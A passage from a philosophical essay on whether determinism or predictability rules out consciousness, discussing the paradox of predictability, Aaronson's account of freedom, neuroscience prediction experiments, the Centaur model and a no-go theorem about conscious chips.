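The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers, whose analysis Takács sets out, explain the paradox by distinguishing embedded from external predictors. An embedded predictor is a physical part of the universe it predicts, while an external predictor is an imagined one outside the universe, with perfect knowledge and no effect on what it predicts. According to Rummens and Cuypers, the paradox arises only if the predictor is embedded, its forecast reaches the device in time, and the device then does the opposite. An external predictor sends the device no forecast. It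 can correctly predict that the computer will press, say, the blue button and that the red bulb will therefore light, because both events follow from the earlier state of the universe and the laws of nature.

The paradox refutes the idea that a predictor inside the universe could correctly announce every event in advance, but it does not refute determinism, because the universe in this story has only one possible future. Rummens (2022) adds in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* that the computer may even have the right answer in its memory. It could work out that it will press blue and that the red bulb will light, but pressing red to announce this would make it false. An engineer who watched through a window and kept quiet could also make the correct forecast.

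Some philosophers have doubts about the external predictor. *On the Empirical Significance of Pure Determinism* (1978) quotes an earlier version of the distinction, in which the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars separated "epistemic predictability", by a predictor in the system, from "logical predictability", which means only that a description of a later state follows from the laws and a description of an earlier one. Sellars admitted that there is a strong case that it is a mistake to call the second kind predictability. Rummens similarly concedes that an external predictor's powers are unclear and that it may be best to drop the idea. Little would be lost, because the definition of determinism does not mention a predictor.

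Takács draws a stronger conclusion, that the paradox refutes "scientific determinism". By this she means the view that someone could use laws and earlier conditions to calculate every event exactly in advance, so her definition of determinism includes predictability. She defends the definition partly by arguing that physicists contrast quantum mechanics with full predictability. She also argues that Rummens and Cuypers overlook predictors that predict themselves.

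To adapt an example from Takács, suppose that Peter's brain is deterministic. A computer with complete data about his brain calculates that he will choose tea at noon, and Peter reads this on a screen. Reading it changes his brain, so the data used in the calculation are now out of date. He can run the calculation again with the change included, but reading the new result changes his brain again. Takács concludes that Peter can never predict his own choices.

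Reading a forecast does not always make it false. If Peter likes tea, he may read that he will choose tea and then choose it. If the circuit in the box lit the bulb that matched the button, every forecast would come true. Even when a forecast fails, each state of Peter's brain has only one possible future. Reading the forecast changes the state of his brain, and determinism allows different states to lead to different choices. Takács's argument therefore counts against scientific determinism as she defines it, but not against determinism in the usual sense.

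Takács draws support from the philosopher Victor Gijsbers, who traces the paradox to the halting problem. By her account, he argues that even a predictor outside the universe can fail if something inside the universe can run the same algorithm. A device could use that algorithm to compute what it is predicted to do, and then do something else. Rummens accepts that the example is technically correct but finds it artificial, and he denies that all cases of the paradox depend on undecidability. He adds that a device inside the universe could never detect what an external predictor was doing, or even that it existed. In any case, Gijsbers concludes only that perfect knowledge of deterministic laws "does not imply complete predictability", which is compatible with determinism.

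Syrakos hopes that people have free will and are more than physical systems, and he had considered using the paradox to support this. He decided that it shows only that you cannot correctly predict something while acting to make your prediction false. That seems right, but this limit would still apply to Laplace's intelligence if that intelligence were part of the world, however much it knew and however fast it calculated.

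### Predictable without being determined

A system can also be predictable without being deterministic. According to standard quantum mechanics, two atoms of radioactive iodine-131 can be in exactly the same state, yet one decays today and the other next month. The theory gives only the probability of decay, which is one half over the half-life of about eight days. No one could predict when a particular atom will decay, however much they knew about it.

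The number of atoms that decay is another matter. If N atoms each have an independent probability of one half, the expected number of decays in a half-life is N/2, and the typical deviation from it (the standard deviation) is √N/2. Dividing the deviation by the expected number gives a relative error of

(√N/2) / (N/2) = 1/√N.

With 100 atoms, we should expect about 50 decays, give or take 5, an error of ten per cent. With 10²⁰ atoms (about a fiftieth of a gram of iodine), we should expect 5 × 10¹⁹ decays, give or take 5 × 10⁹, an error of one part in 10¹⁰. So physicists can forecast the iodine's decay over a week with great accuracy, even though no law fixes when any given atom will decay, but nobody can say where the deterministic bead will be in a few minutes.

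This is statistical predictability, which covers the total but not the single events. Suppes makes a similar point about coins. A thousand tosses can come out in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different ways, but probability theory yields laws about long series of tosses that hold with probability one. He calls such laws deterministic, though he admits this stretches the word. It seems clearer to say that an indeterministic process can have highly predictable features.

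If a predictor could use the present state and the laws to work out every detail of the future with certainty, the system would have to be deterministic. But no human forecast, including the one Tom's sister made, predicts the future this fully.

### Coin tosses from a deterministic rule

Determinism and predictability can also differ because a deterministic system can look exactly like a chance process. Suppose an observer cannot see the bead but has two lamps, one that lights when the bead is on the left half of the wire and one that lights when it is on the right. If the bead starts at 0.0110… in binary, she sees left, right, right, left, which gives her the digits of the starting position.

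Suppose also that the bead is equally likely to start anywhere on the wire. Half of all starting positions begin with the digit 0, a quarter begin with 00 and an eighth with 000. In general, any particular string of n digits has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, the same as any particular series of n fair coin tosses. The observer's record therefore has exactly the same statistics as independent fair coin tosses, as Nolland (2025) points out in *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts*. If she received one record from the bead and another from genuinely random tosses of a fair coin, she could not tell which was which, however long they were.

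Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, explains how this can happen. An observation usually covers many states. For example, positions 0.1 and 0.3 both count as "left", but 0.1 leads to 0.2, also on the left, while 0.3 leads to 0.6, on the right. So the observation after "left" is sometimes "left" and sometimes "right", even though each exact position has only one successor. Werndl calls two descriptions observationally equivalent if they have the same possible observations and give the same probabilities for every sequence of them.

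Better instruments do not remove the appearance of chance. If four lamps showed which quarter of the wire the bead was on, the observer would know two digits at a time and could predict which half the bead would jump to next, but not the half after that. However many digits she can read, each jump brings in a new one that is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

Werndl proves a more general result for a wide class of deterministic systems that run backwards as well as forwards. If an observation of such a system distinguishes a finite number of values, the sequence of observed values will be partly random, because at least one value will have two or more possible successors. The doubling map does not run backwards, so she uses a related example called the baker's system, which keeps the digits that the doubling map throws away. It stretches a square to twice its width and half its height, cuts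 the resulting strip in two, and puts the right half on top of the left. A particle bouncing between suitably placed mirrors would follow the same rule.

Conversely, for every process governed by laws of chance, there is a deterministic system that yields the same predictions. The simplest way to construct one is to write the whole series of outcomes into the starting state and reveal them one at a time. Nolland reports that Werndl calls this a "cheat". Werndl therefore also proves a less artificial result, that some deterministic systems used in science give the same predictions as a common type of chance process at every level of observation.

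Suppes relies on a similar theorem by the mathematician Donald Ornstein, which Ornstein and Benjamin Weiss discussed in a 1991 survey. The simplest case is a billiard ball moving on a table with a rounded obstacle. We can treat the ball as obeying the deterministic laws of classical mechanics or as following a chance process, and we cannot decide between the two descriptions however many observations we make. Suppes concludes that determinism and indeterminism, as general claims about the universe, both go far beyond any possible evidence.

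This conclusion seems too strong. Suppes only conjectures that the theorem extends to most complex physical processes, and says it does not cover quantum phenomena. *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions* (2013), which extends the results to systems that change continuously, calls some of his claims and some of Ornstein and Weiss's misleading. Scientists can also prefer one description for reasons other than its fit with observations, such as its simplicity or its agreement with the rest of physics. Nolland accepts that such reasons exist but considers them more provisional than the evidence that both descriptions share.

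Still, the results create a difficulty for anyone who thinks that determinism excludes consciousness. Imagine two machines that light a left or right lamp every second. A bead following the doubling map controls one, and genuine chance controls the other. On this view, only the machine controlled by chance could be conscious. Yet no one could tell from a record of the lamps which machine was which, because the difference depends on digits of the bead's position that are too small to measure.

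It is harder to tell whether a brain is deterministic than whether a computer is. Engineers design a chip to follow a known rule, so they have good reason to call its steps deterministic whatever its output looks like. We have no such design to rely on for the brain, and if it resembles the billiard table in the relevant respects, observing it with limited accuracy will not show whether it is deterministic. Someone who argues that computers lack experience because they are deterministic, and that people have it because they are not, therefore needs evidence about brains that may be very hard to get. A defender of this argument could reply that consciousness may depend on facts that nobody can check. That is possible, but then a brain's unpredictable behavior would not help show that the brain is not deterministic.

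### Deterministic at one level, indeterministic at another

The bead's exact position changes deterministically, while the sequence of lamps is random. Both descriptions are correct, but they describe the same system at different levels of detail. List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that this is common, because what is possible for a system depends on which facts about its present state we hold fixed. There may be only one possible next state if we hold fixed every detail, as in a micro-level description, but several if we hold fixed only the broader features in a macro-level description. For example, a bead at 0.1 must go to 0.2, but if we specify only that the bead is on the left, it may go to either side.

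List answers the objection that a computer program cannot have free will because its algorithms are deterministic. In his view, a system has free will if it acts on goals and beliefs, has alternatives to choose from, and controls what it does. These alternatives need to exist only at the level where we describe the system as an agent. A computer's logic gates may allow just one next step, while the best way to explain the system's behaviour is to describe it as choosing between several options.

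An obvious objection is that these alternatives exist only because we have left something out. The bead on the left has two possible successors only if we ignore its other digits, and that doesn't give it a choice. List can agree about the bead, which has no goals or beliefs. He also denies free will to a simple chess computer, because we can explain its moves just as well without calling it an agent. But he thinks that for people, and perhaps for some AI systems, explanations in terms of choice are useful in a way that no lower-level explanation can practically replace. A critic is most likely to disagree with him about whether this usefulness makes the alternatives real.

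List does not think free choices must be unpredictable, and he treats free will as separate from consciousness. But his argument about levels still matters for the claim that determinism excludes consciousness, because anyone who makes that claim has to say which level they mean. If they mean logic gates, the comparable level in a human is presumably cells or molecules, and whether those are deterministic is a question for physics and biology. If they mean beliefs and choices, a program with deterministic gates may have as many possible next steps as Tom had when the researcher asked him about the sea and the mountains.

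## Whether predictability belongs to the system or to the observer

Two people can look at the same system and differ in how well they can predict it. This suggests a short reply, sometimes called epistemic because it concerns what observers know, to anyone who thinks that predictability excludes consciousness:

1. Whether an observer can predict a system depends partly on the observer's information and computing power.
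2. An observer can gain information or computing power without anything changing in the system.
3. If nothing changes in a conscious system, it does not stop being conscious.
4. Therefore, a conscious system does not stop being conscious just because an observer becomes able to predict it.

### One person and two observers

Suppose Tom has a toothache, and two laboratories have the same very detailed scan of his body and the room he is in. The first laboratory's computer can work out the next hour of his behaviour and brain activity in ten minutes. The second laboratory's older computer takes a week. Tom is therefore predictable to the first laboratory but not to the second. If predictability excluded consciousness, he would be in pain for the second laboratory but not for the first. That makes no sense, because whether his tooth hurts doesn't depend on who is trying to predict him.

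If one successful predictor anywhere were enough to rule out consciousness, Tom's toothache would stop when the first laboratory installed a computer that could predict his behavior, even though nobody had touched him. He would still hold his jaw and ask for aspirin, as the laboratory predicted.

A philosopher might question premise 3, because some facts about a person depend on distant events. A woman becomes a widow when her husband dies at sea, even if she doesn't learn of it for a month. But being a widow is a relation to someone else, and it is hard to see why a toothache would be a relation to a computer in another city.

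The defender would do better to concede the argument and change the claim. Perhaps what matters is whether it is possible to predict Tom at all, not whether anyone can predict him now. Buying a computer does not change what is possible, so the epistemic reply no longer applies. The defender then has to explain what "possible" means. The claim is about determinism if "possible" covers an external predictor that has perfect knowledge without measuring anything, but it is about a different property if "possible" covers only machines that could exist in our universe.

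### Determinism without predictability

Aaronson discusses both options, though he is writing mainly about freedom and tries not to address consciousness directly. Applying his arguments to experience therefore goes beyond what he claims. He imagines an opponent who believes that earlier causes determine everything, and who attributes our frequent inability to predict events to our own limitations rather than to nature.

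Aaronson answers that determinism without predictability is empty. A religious person might believe in an encyclopedia that lists every future event and that only God can read. A secular person might insist that the present state of the universe contains, by definition, all the data that fix the future, even if no measurement could reveal some of them. If two systems seem to be in the same state and then behave differently, the secular person can always add a hidden difference to the description of that state. This kind of determinism therefore fits every logically possible world, and Aaronson thinks it cannot threaten anyone's freedom. To be a serious claim, it needs some further requirement, such as simplicity or, best of all, actual predictability.

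He seems right about the encyclopedia. But determinism in the sense of unique evolution is a claim about particular laws and a particular account of what belongs to a system's state. We can check mathematically, without predicting anything, that the rule for the bead on the wire is deterministic and the standard theory of iodine-131 is not. The much weaker claim that some deterministic description fits the world is empty because, as Werndl showed, one can always get such a description by writing the outcomes into the starting state.

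The argument has a consequence for consciousness that Aaronson does not draw. If the empty kind of determinism is true of every possible world, it is true of ours, and we have experiences. So this kind of determinism cannot exclude consciousness, and anyone who says that determinism does must mean a stronger kind.

### Predictability without a particular observer

Aaronson's other answer defines predictability without reference to any particular observer. He asks whether any technology consistent with the laws of physics would let an outside observer learn enough about a system, without destroying it, to calculate accurate probabilities for what it will do. Physicists use "can" in a similar way when they ask whether a signal can get from one place to another, regardless of whether anyone has laid a cable. Likewise, it does not matter if nobody could build the predicting machine in the next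 thousand years, as long as it would obey the laws of physics. Without that limit, every system would count as predictable, because we can always imagine a god who predicts it.

An appendix to the essay gives a more exact version. A predictor watches a system from time 0 to time t. It receives a copy of the signals that reach the system, which for a person would include what her eyes and ears pick up, and it may interact with her in permitted ways, such as by asking questions. At time t it must produce a rule that gives the probability of each later behaviour, whatever signals arrive in the meantime. Write E for the predictor's probabilities and D for the true ones, meaning those that a godlike being would give if it knew the exact state of the system and its surroundings. The gap between them is

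‖E − D‖ = ½ Σ |E(x) − D(x)|,

where the sum covers every possible behaviour x. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.9 that Tom will choose the mountains and 0.1 that he will choose the sea, and the predictor gives 0.8 and 0.2. The gap is then ½(0.1 + 0.1), or 0.1.

Aaronson calls a class of systems mechanistic if, for any margin of error and risk of failure we choose, however small, some predictor can meet both when estimating the probabilities of a system's behavior after watching it for long enough. Otherwise he calls the class free. Thermostats and digital computers are mechanistic, and so are radioactive atoms, because the predictor only has to get the probabilities right. The definition applies to classes, such as all human beings, rather than to individuals, because a machine that already contained a perfect copy of one person could trivially predict her.

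The definition leaves some choices to us. Aaronson points out that we could predict a woman's behaviour very reliably by shooting her and forecasting that she will lie on the ground. We want to exclude this method because it changes her, but asking her to sign a consent form changes her too. He sees no alternative to stipulating which interventions are allowed. We also have to choose which incoming signals the predictor receives. If we leave out too many, even a thermostat could count as free, because someone might turn its dial without the predictor detecting it. The definition also sets no limit on watching time, so human beings would count as mechanistic even if the predictor needed to watch each person for 10¹⁰⁰ years.

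Once we have made these choices, the two laboratories must give the same answer about Tom, because the question is no longer about either of them. This removes the relativity that the epistemic reply relied on, but it does not show that the resulting property matters to experience. A brain's weight is also independent of observers, and nobody thinks it decides whether the brain feels pain. Aaronson's reason for thinking the property matters concerns only freedom. He finds it hard to see why, if a machine could in practice predict everything a person does, we would still say she had free will instead of admitting that we understand how she works.

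Aaronson also describes a case that is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the property to experience. A deterministic computer runs a program that converses so well that none of its many correspondents suspects it is not human. A gerbil moves around in a box nearby, and sensors send its movements to the computer, which sometimes uses them to choose between two equally good replies. If nobody can give reliable probabilities for the gerbil's movements, nobody can do so for the program's replies. If someone disconnects the gerbil, anyone with a copy of the program can predict what it will say. Aaronson considers this the most serious objection aimed specifically at his own account of freedom. He replies that the gerbil is easy to detach, whereas the source of a brain's unpredictability may be impossible to separate from its thinking.

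We may not know whether the program feels anything, but it is very hard to believe that connecting it to a gerbil would change whether it does. A defender could borrow Aaronson's reply and say that only unpredictability involved in thinking counts. But that is a claim about how a system is built, and the defender would still need to argue that experience depends on its being built that way.

Even the link between predictability and freedom is open to dispute, because predicting a choice is different from controlling it. If a woman knows that peanuts could kill her, her friends can predict almost with certainty that she will refuse satay with peanut sauce, because her choice follows reliably from what she knows and wants. Their prediction does not make her refuse. If nobody could even put odds on whether she would eat it, she would have less control over her life.

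Aaronson accepts that a person could be free in a world of impersonal laws, but he cannot accept that she would be free if an actual machine predicted all her choices and let her check its predictions afterwards. He thinks a series of correct predictions in sealed envelopes would probably radically change how she saw herself. That is plausible, but her dismay on opening the envelopes would itself be a conscious experience.

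### When a predictor becomes a copy

Aaronson also argues that a perfect predictor of a person is operationally no different from a second copy of her. He means that if both respond to every situation exactly as she would, we have no basis for calling one the real person and the other a model.

Aaronson illustrates this with Newcomb's paradox, in which a predictor offers you two closed boxes. You may take only the first box or both. The second box always contains $1,000. The first contains $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that you would take it alone, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. Aaronson points out that you could base your decision on anything, such as whether an obscure childhood friend's name has an even number of letters. A reliable predictor would therefore need access to that name and to anything else that might sway you. He concludes that the predictor would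 have to contain a simulation detailed enough to be another copy of you.

This argument is persuasive only if the predictor has to be nearly perfect. A predictor that was right about the boxes nine times in ten might need only a questionnaire about your attitude to risk. The argument also relies on tests of behaviour, which may not reveal everything. Two calculators can give the same answers to every sum on an exam even if one calculates them and the other looks them up in a table. Someone who thinks experience depends on the inner process, or on living tissue, can accept that the predictor responds exactly as the person does and still deny that it feels anything.

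A functionalist would probably disagree, and say that if the laboratory predicts Tom's hour by running a simulation that preserves the causal roles of his brain states, the simulation has a toothache too. But it would be odd to treat the simulation's toothache as evidence that Tom doesn't have one. So the copying argument doesn't support the claim that predictability excludes consciousness, whichever view of the mind we take.

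Aaronson argues that copying minds creates puzzles about identity. For example, if someone transmits a scan of you to Mars and builds a duplicate there, it is unclear whether you should expect to wake up on Mars or on Earth. He regards such puzzles as a reason to care whether minds can be copied, but not as evidence that copying is impossible.

Many forecasts do not involve anything like a copy. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* describes a game that Aaronson proposed in a talk, in which a questioner tries to tell a person from a computer model of her brain. The size of the smallest program that reproduces her answers measures how unpredictable she is. The article's next example is a toddler who says "no" to everything. A one-line program can reproduce these answers, so the toddler counts as completely predictable, even though toddlers say "no" precisely to exercise their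 will and nobody knows when this one will stop.

The one-line program shows that the toddler's answers follow a simple pattern. Nothing in it corresponds to the pleasure he may take in refusing, so its success is not evidence either way about whether he feels any. If a simulation of every cell in his brain gave the right answers, that would be good evidence that his behaviour follows from his physical make-up. But whatever in his brain gives rise to the pleasure would have a counterpart in the simulation, so its success would not show that he feels no pleasure.

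### How predictable people are

Researchers have tried to predict people's choices from their brain activity and from their past behaviour. *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* describes the best-known brain experiment, by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues. Participants watched a clock, decided when to flex a wrist, and noted when they felt the urge. By their reports, the urge came about 200 milliseconds before they moved, but the researchers could detect a change in the brain's electrical activity, called the readiness potential, about 550 milliseconds before the movement.

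Aaronson notes that this experiment did not establish how often the readiness potential appeared without a movement following, so it was unclear how well anyone could use it to predict a movement. The result is therefore not yet a prediction, although people often take it to show that the brain decides before the person does.

In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used a scanner that tracked blood oxygen in the brain to try to predict which of two buttons a person would freely choose to press. According to *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, participants also watched a stream of letters and reported which letter was showing when they made up their minds. The researchers trained a program to recognise the patterns of brain activity that went with each choice and then tested it on new data, according to *Free Will and Neuroscience*. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*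 reports that the program was right 55 to 60 per cent of the time, up to seven seconds before participants were aware of deciding. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

The amount of information in such a forecast is small. If the two buttons are equally likely and the program is equally accurate for both, a forecast with accuracy p supplies

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits, where one bit would settle the choice. For p = 0.6 this is about 0.03 bits. Aaronson once wrote a simple program that asked people to type G or H in any order and guessed the next letter from patterns in the earlier ones. It was right about 70 per cent of the time, which gives about 0.12 bits, four times as much, without a scanner. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differed and Soon's team took steps to rule out such patterns, including long delays between choices. Aaronson suggests testing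 the two methods against each other.

Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using UItra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the button experiment with a more powerful scanner. Soon was one of the researchers, so the repeat was not independent. Also in 2011, Itzhak Fried and colleagues published recordings from single nerve cells. *Probing for intentions* describes cells, in two regions towards the front of the brain, whose activity rises or falls steadily before a voluntary movement.

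It is less clear what these early signals are. *Free will debates* warns that the activity Soon's team found is open to more than one interpretation. For the readiness potential, Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2012. In their model, activity x in the brain changes over each short time Δt by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + noise.

Here I is a weak, steady push towards moving, which comes from the instruction to move at some point, and kx is a leak that pulls the activity back down. The person moves when x happens to cross a threshold, which most rises in x don't reach. But if researchers average only the activity that came before movements, they will find a smooth build-up, even though nothing had been decided when it began. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* explains that, on this account, the decision comes only about 150 milliseconds before the movement,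 close to when people say they made it.

*Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (Schurger, 2018) later gave the model more realistic noise, in which each fluctuation depends on earlier ones. If the model is right, an observer who saw the early part of a rise could not be confident that a movement would follow. The brain could still be deterministic, since a deterministic process could produce the noise. *Probing for intentions* still describes the meaning of the readiness potential as contested.

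The largest attempt to predict people from their behaviour is Centaur, an AI model. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama, Meta's language model, on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They kept back a tenth of the participants and tested whether Centaur could predict each one's next response from what that person had done so far. It did better than specialised psychological models in all but one experiment.

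Binz and colleagues scored each model by the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the response the person made, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, the specialised models 0.56 and the original Llama 0.58. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.64, 0.57 and 0.56. Centaur predicted people's responses modestly better than the other models did, but it was still far from predicting all of them.

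In one experiment, a one-line formula did as well as Centaur, a model with 70 billion parameters. Participants chose between two products, each rated by four experts. Binz and colleagues looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and a simpler model missed, then found a formula that combined two rules of thumb, counting the positive ratings and giving more weight to the better experts. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, the formula scored 71.7 and Centaur 72.5. Presumably the participants had experiences while they compared the products, whether we predict their choices with the formula or with Centaur.

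Predicting people is also easier than behaving like them. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain this with a task in which one option pays off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, until the odds switch after 50 turns. A model that usually repeats the last choice will predict a sensible player fairly well, because such a player seldom changes. But when the model plays by itself, it keeps choosing the same option after the odds switch.

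When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play, it adapted only weakly to the switch, and in some runs not at all, even though it predicted choices better than Llama did. The choices it predicted in this task came from a standard learning model, not from people. Centaur also failed to reproduce important features of human behaviour in a second task that compares short and long games. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur's average score and tendency to explore on that task were close to those of people. The two teams measured different things, so both results could be right.

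Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions the inference from reproducing human choices to sharing the mechanisms behind them. Both criticisms make it harder to treat a good predictor as a copy of the person it predicts. Aaronson could reply that his argument applies only to perfect predictors and that Centaur is far from perfect.

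Models can also predict particular individuals. *The AI interviewer* describes a project that interviewed more than 1,000 people and built an AI agent to represent each one. The agents reproduced the people's answers to a large social survey nearly as reliably as the people themselves did two weeks later. The agents came this close partly because people change their own answers, and survey answers are easier to predict than some other things people do. Aaronson imagines a machine that correctly predicts which dinners, films and socks most people will choose but keeps missing their life-changing decisions. He suspects it would shake their belief in their own freedom only slightly.

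### Consciousness by degrees

Nobody in these experiments was completely predictable, so the results do not test the claim that complete predictability excludes consciousness. But someone could also claim that the more predictable a system is, the less conscious it is.

If "predictable" means predictable by existing methods, the epistemic reply applies again. The people in Centaur's test group became more predictable when Binz and colleagues finished training the model, long after many of them had taken part in the experiments, but this did not make them less conscious. If it means predictable by the best physically possible method, the experiments give only a lower limit on how predictable people are. An accuracy of 60 per cent from a brain scan is consistent with 99 per cent from some future scanner, so on this reading we would have no idea how conscious anyone is, including ourselves.

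The view also implies strange rankings of experiences. A person trying to type G and H at random would be more conscious the more random her typing was. The woman with the kidney stone would be less conscious when her pain was so bad that she could only cry out. A machine that tossed a fair coin to choose between two buttons would count as more conscious than any of Soon's participants, since nobody could predict its choices with better than 50 per cent accuracy.

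A defender could avoid the last result by following Aaronson and counting only Knightian uncertainty as unpredictability. The coin would then count as fully predictable. But we would then need to know whether people's choices have stable probabilities that a predictor could learn. How often Soon's program or Centaur was right would no longer matter, because a modest success rate does not show whether such probabilities exist.

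One of Centaur's results counts especially against the view. Binz and colleagues tested it on four economic games in which the other player was either a person or an artificial agent with similar overall statistics. Centaur predicted the people's responses with 64 per cent accuracy and the artificial agent's with 35 per cent, which is not surprising, since its extra training was on human choices. But if we judged consciousness by how poorly Centaur predicts behaviour, we would conclude that the artificial agent was more conscious than the people. The agent's programmer, who knows how it works, would probably reach the opposite conclusion.

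## Whether a deterministic mechanism leaves consciousness anything to do

Tom's toothache does not depend on whether a laboratory can predict him. But determinism raises another worry that has nothing to do with predictors. Tom is holding his jaw, and the obvious explanation is that his tooth hurts. If the laws of nature and the state of his nerves a second earlier already fixed that his hand would rise, the pain seems to have had nothing to do. The argument runs as follows:

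1. In a deterministic physical system, earlier physical states and the laws fix every later physical state.
2. If earlier physical states and the laws fix every later physical state of a system, consciousness makes no difference to what the system does.
3. In a conscious system, consciousness makes a difference to what the system does.
4. Therefore, no deterministic physical system is conscious.

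The argument is valid, but at most it excludes consciousness from systems whose physical states alone fix their future. Suppose pain were something non-physical that moved Tom's hand according to a strict law. His physical states alone would not fix his future, but his physical and mental states together would, so he would still be deterministic as a whole.

Epiphenomenalists reject premise 3. Functionalists usually reject premise 2, because they think the pain is one of the states that fix what the brain does, under another description. Anyone who accepts both premises and is sure that people are conscious has to say that physical causes do not completely fix what a human brain does.

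### Huxley's automata and James's dice

The English biologist T. H. Huxley thought that animals are conscious but that physical causes determine what they do. In an 1874 lecture, *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, he described a frog that had lost the front part of its brain. When he slowly turned over the hand it was sitting on, the frog climbed round to keep its balance. Huxley took such cases to show that nerves and muscles can produce well-adapted movements without guidance from consciousness. He compared consciousness to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which accompanies the engine's work without influencing it, and he called human beings "conscious automata".

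The frog is weak evidence for this conclusion. An autopilot can hold an aircraft level, but that doesn't show the pilot does nothing during a landing. Huxley's view also has an awkward consequence. If pain has no influence on the body, Tom would have said "my tooth hurts" even if he had felt nothing, as long as his brain had been in the same state.

The American psychologist William James replied in *Are We Automata?* (1879) and repeated much of the reply in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He argued that a simple nervous system gives a few fixed responses, while the upper part of the human brain is unstable and can respond to very slight differences. This instability makes it adaptable but also liable to go wrong. James suggested that consciousness corrects the fault by favouring the brain processes that serve the creature's interests and holding back the others.

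James pointed out that we are most vividly conscious when we hesitate, and hardly conscious of habitual actions. He also noted that harmful things mostly hurt and beneficial things are mostly pleasant. If feelings had no effect on behaviour, burns could just as easily have felt pleasant, because natural selection could not have matched pain to harm and pleasure to benefit.

This last argument is a serious problem for Huxley, who would have to treat the match as a lucky feature of the laws that link brains to feelings. But it supports only premise 3, because a deterministic mechanism in which pain makes an animal pull its foot out of the fire would have the same advantage. The brain's instability doesn't help either, since an unstable system, like the bead on the wire, can be deterministic.

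The Australian judge and philosopher David Hodgson gave a modern version of James's view, most fully in *Rationality + Consciousness = Free Will* (2012). He argued that laws of nature apply to general features such as mass and charge, but an experience can present a whole that has never existed before. For example, a composer who hears two possible endings to a new melody prefers one because of how the whole melody sounds. Hodgson thought that no law could apply to that whole, so the laws leave the choice open and the composer makes it consciously. Like James, he added that consciousness would have had little evolutionary value if unconscious rule-following could do the same work.

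But general laws apply to new wholes all the time. Newton's law of gravitation covers any arrangement of planets, including ones that have never occurred, and a chess program can evaluate a position that no one has played before. Hodgson could reply that the program only adds up features already specified in its rules. That may be true of simple programs, but his argument also requires that the composer's brain do something different, and the uniqueness of the melody doesn't show that it does.

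### How a chip suppresses deviations

If James is right, consciousness acts on the brain by tipping processes that could easily go either way. Engineers design computer chips to have almost no such processes.

A chip represents 0 and 1 by ranges of voltage. In one older family of 5-volt chips, a gate treats any input below 1.5 volts as 0 and any input above 3.5 volts as 1. It then sends out a fresh signal within about 0.05 volts of either 0 or 5, which engineers call restoring the signal. Suppose a gate sends out 0.05 volts, meaning 0, and interference in the wire adds 0.3 volts. The next gate receives 0.35 volts, still treats it as 0, and again sends out no more than 0.05 volts.

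Without restoration, errors would add up. If each of 1,000 gates added a random error of about 0.3 volts and passed it on, the total would typically be about 0.3 × √1000, or 9.5 volts, nearly twice the range of the signal. Restoration keeps the signal as clean after the thousandth gate as after the first. With the bead on the wire, by contrast, each jump doubles any small error in its position.

Chips also have a clock, which gives each voltage time to settle before the next stage reads it. Memory has further protection. The simplest method stores three copies of each bit and goes by the majority. If each copy independently has a probability p of being wrong, the majority is wrong with probability

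3p² − 2p³.

When p is one in a thousand, this is about three in a million. Real memory chips use codes that work on a similar principle but need fewer extra bits.

Campero and colleagues say that engineers design digital computers to ignore their own analog properties, such as the exact voltage in a wire. Brains seem to use such properties; in smell, for example, the exact timing of a nerve cell's signals may matter as well as their rate. If consciousness worked by slightly altering physical processes, a brain might amplify those changes, but a chip would remove them at the next gate.

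### A no-go theorem for conscious chips

In *The case for neurons*, Kleiner and Ludwig (2024) turned this thought into a mathematical no-go theorem, the term in physics for a proof that certain assumptions rule something out. Their main assumption is that consciousness is "dynamically relevant", meaning that it makes a difference to how a system's states change over time. They conclude that if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems running on present-day processors are not conscious. They do not claim to have established the assumption.

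The definition of dynamical relevance compares a theory of consciousness with a reference theory, such as one in neuroscience or physics, that leaves consciousness out. Consciousness is dynamically relevant relative to that reference theory if a conscious system never develops exactly as the reference theory predicts. Consciousness is in fact dynamically relevant only if this holds for the true theory of consciousness and at least one reference theory.

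The other assumptions concern how manufacturers check chips. Before production, engineers use simulations and proofs to confirm that a design meets its specification, such as the instruction set that most desktop computers use. They have to allow for quantum effects, because electrons can tunnel through the thin insulating layer in a transistor and make it leak current. After production, they test the physical chips.

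We can state both assumptions in a simplified notation. Let C be the sequence of 0s and 1s that the specification requires, Q the course of events that quantum theory predicts for the chip, and R what really happens in it. Write Q|bits and R|bits for those courses of events described only as 0s and 1s. Checking the design is supposed to ensure that

Q|bits = C,

and testing the finished chip is supposed to ensure that

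R|bits = C.

In the simplest case, consciousness is dynamically relevant at the level of bits. If the chip were conscious, R|bits would have to differ from C. But testing has ensured that they are the same, so the chip is not conscious.

The case is harder if consciousness makes a difference only at a level finer than the bits. It might move a few electrons in a transistor, so that R differs from Q, but too few to turn a 0 into a 1. The bits are then exactly as specified, so there is no contradiction yet.

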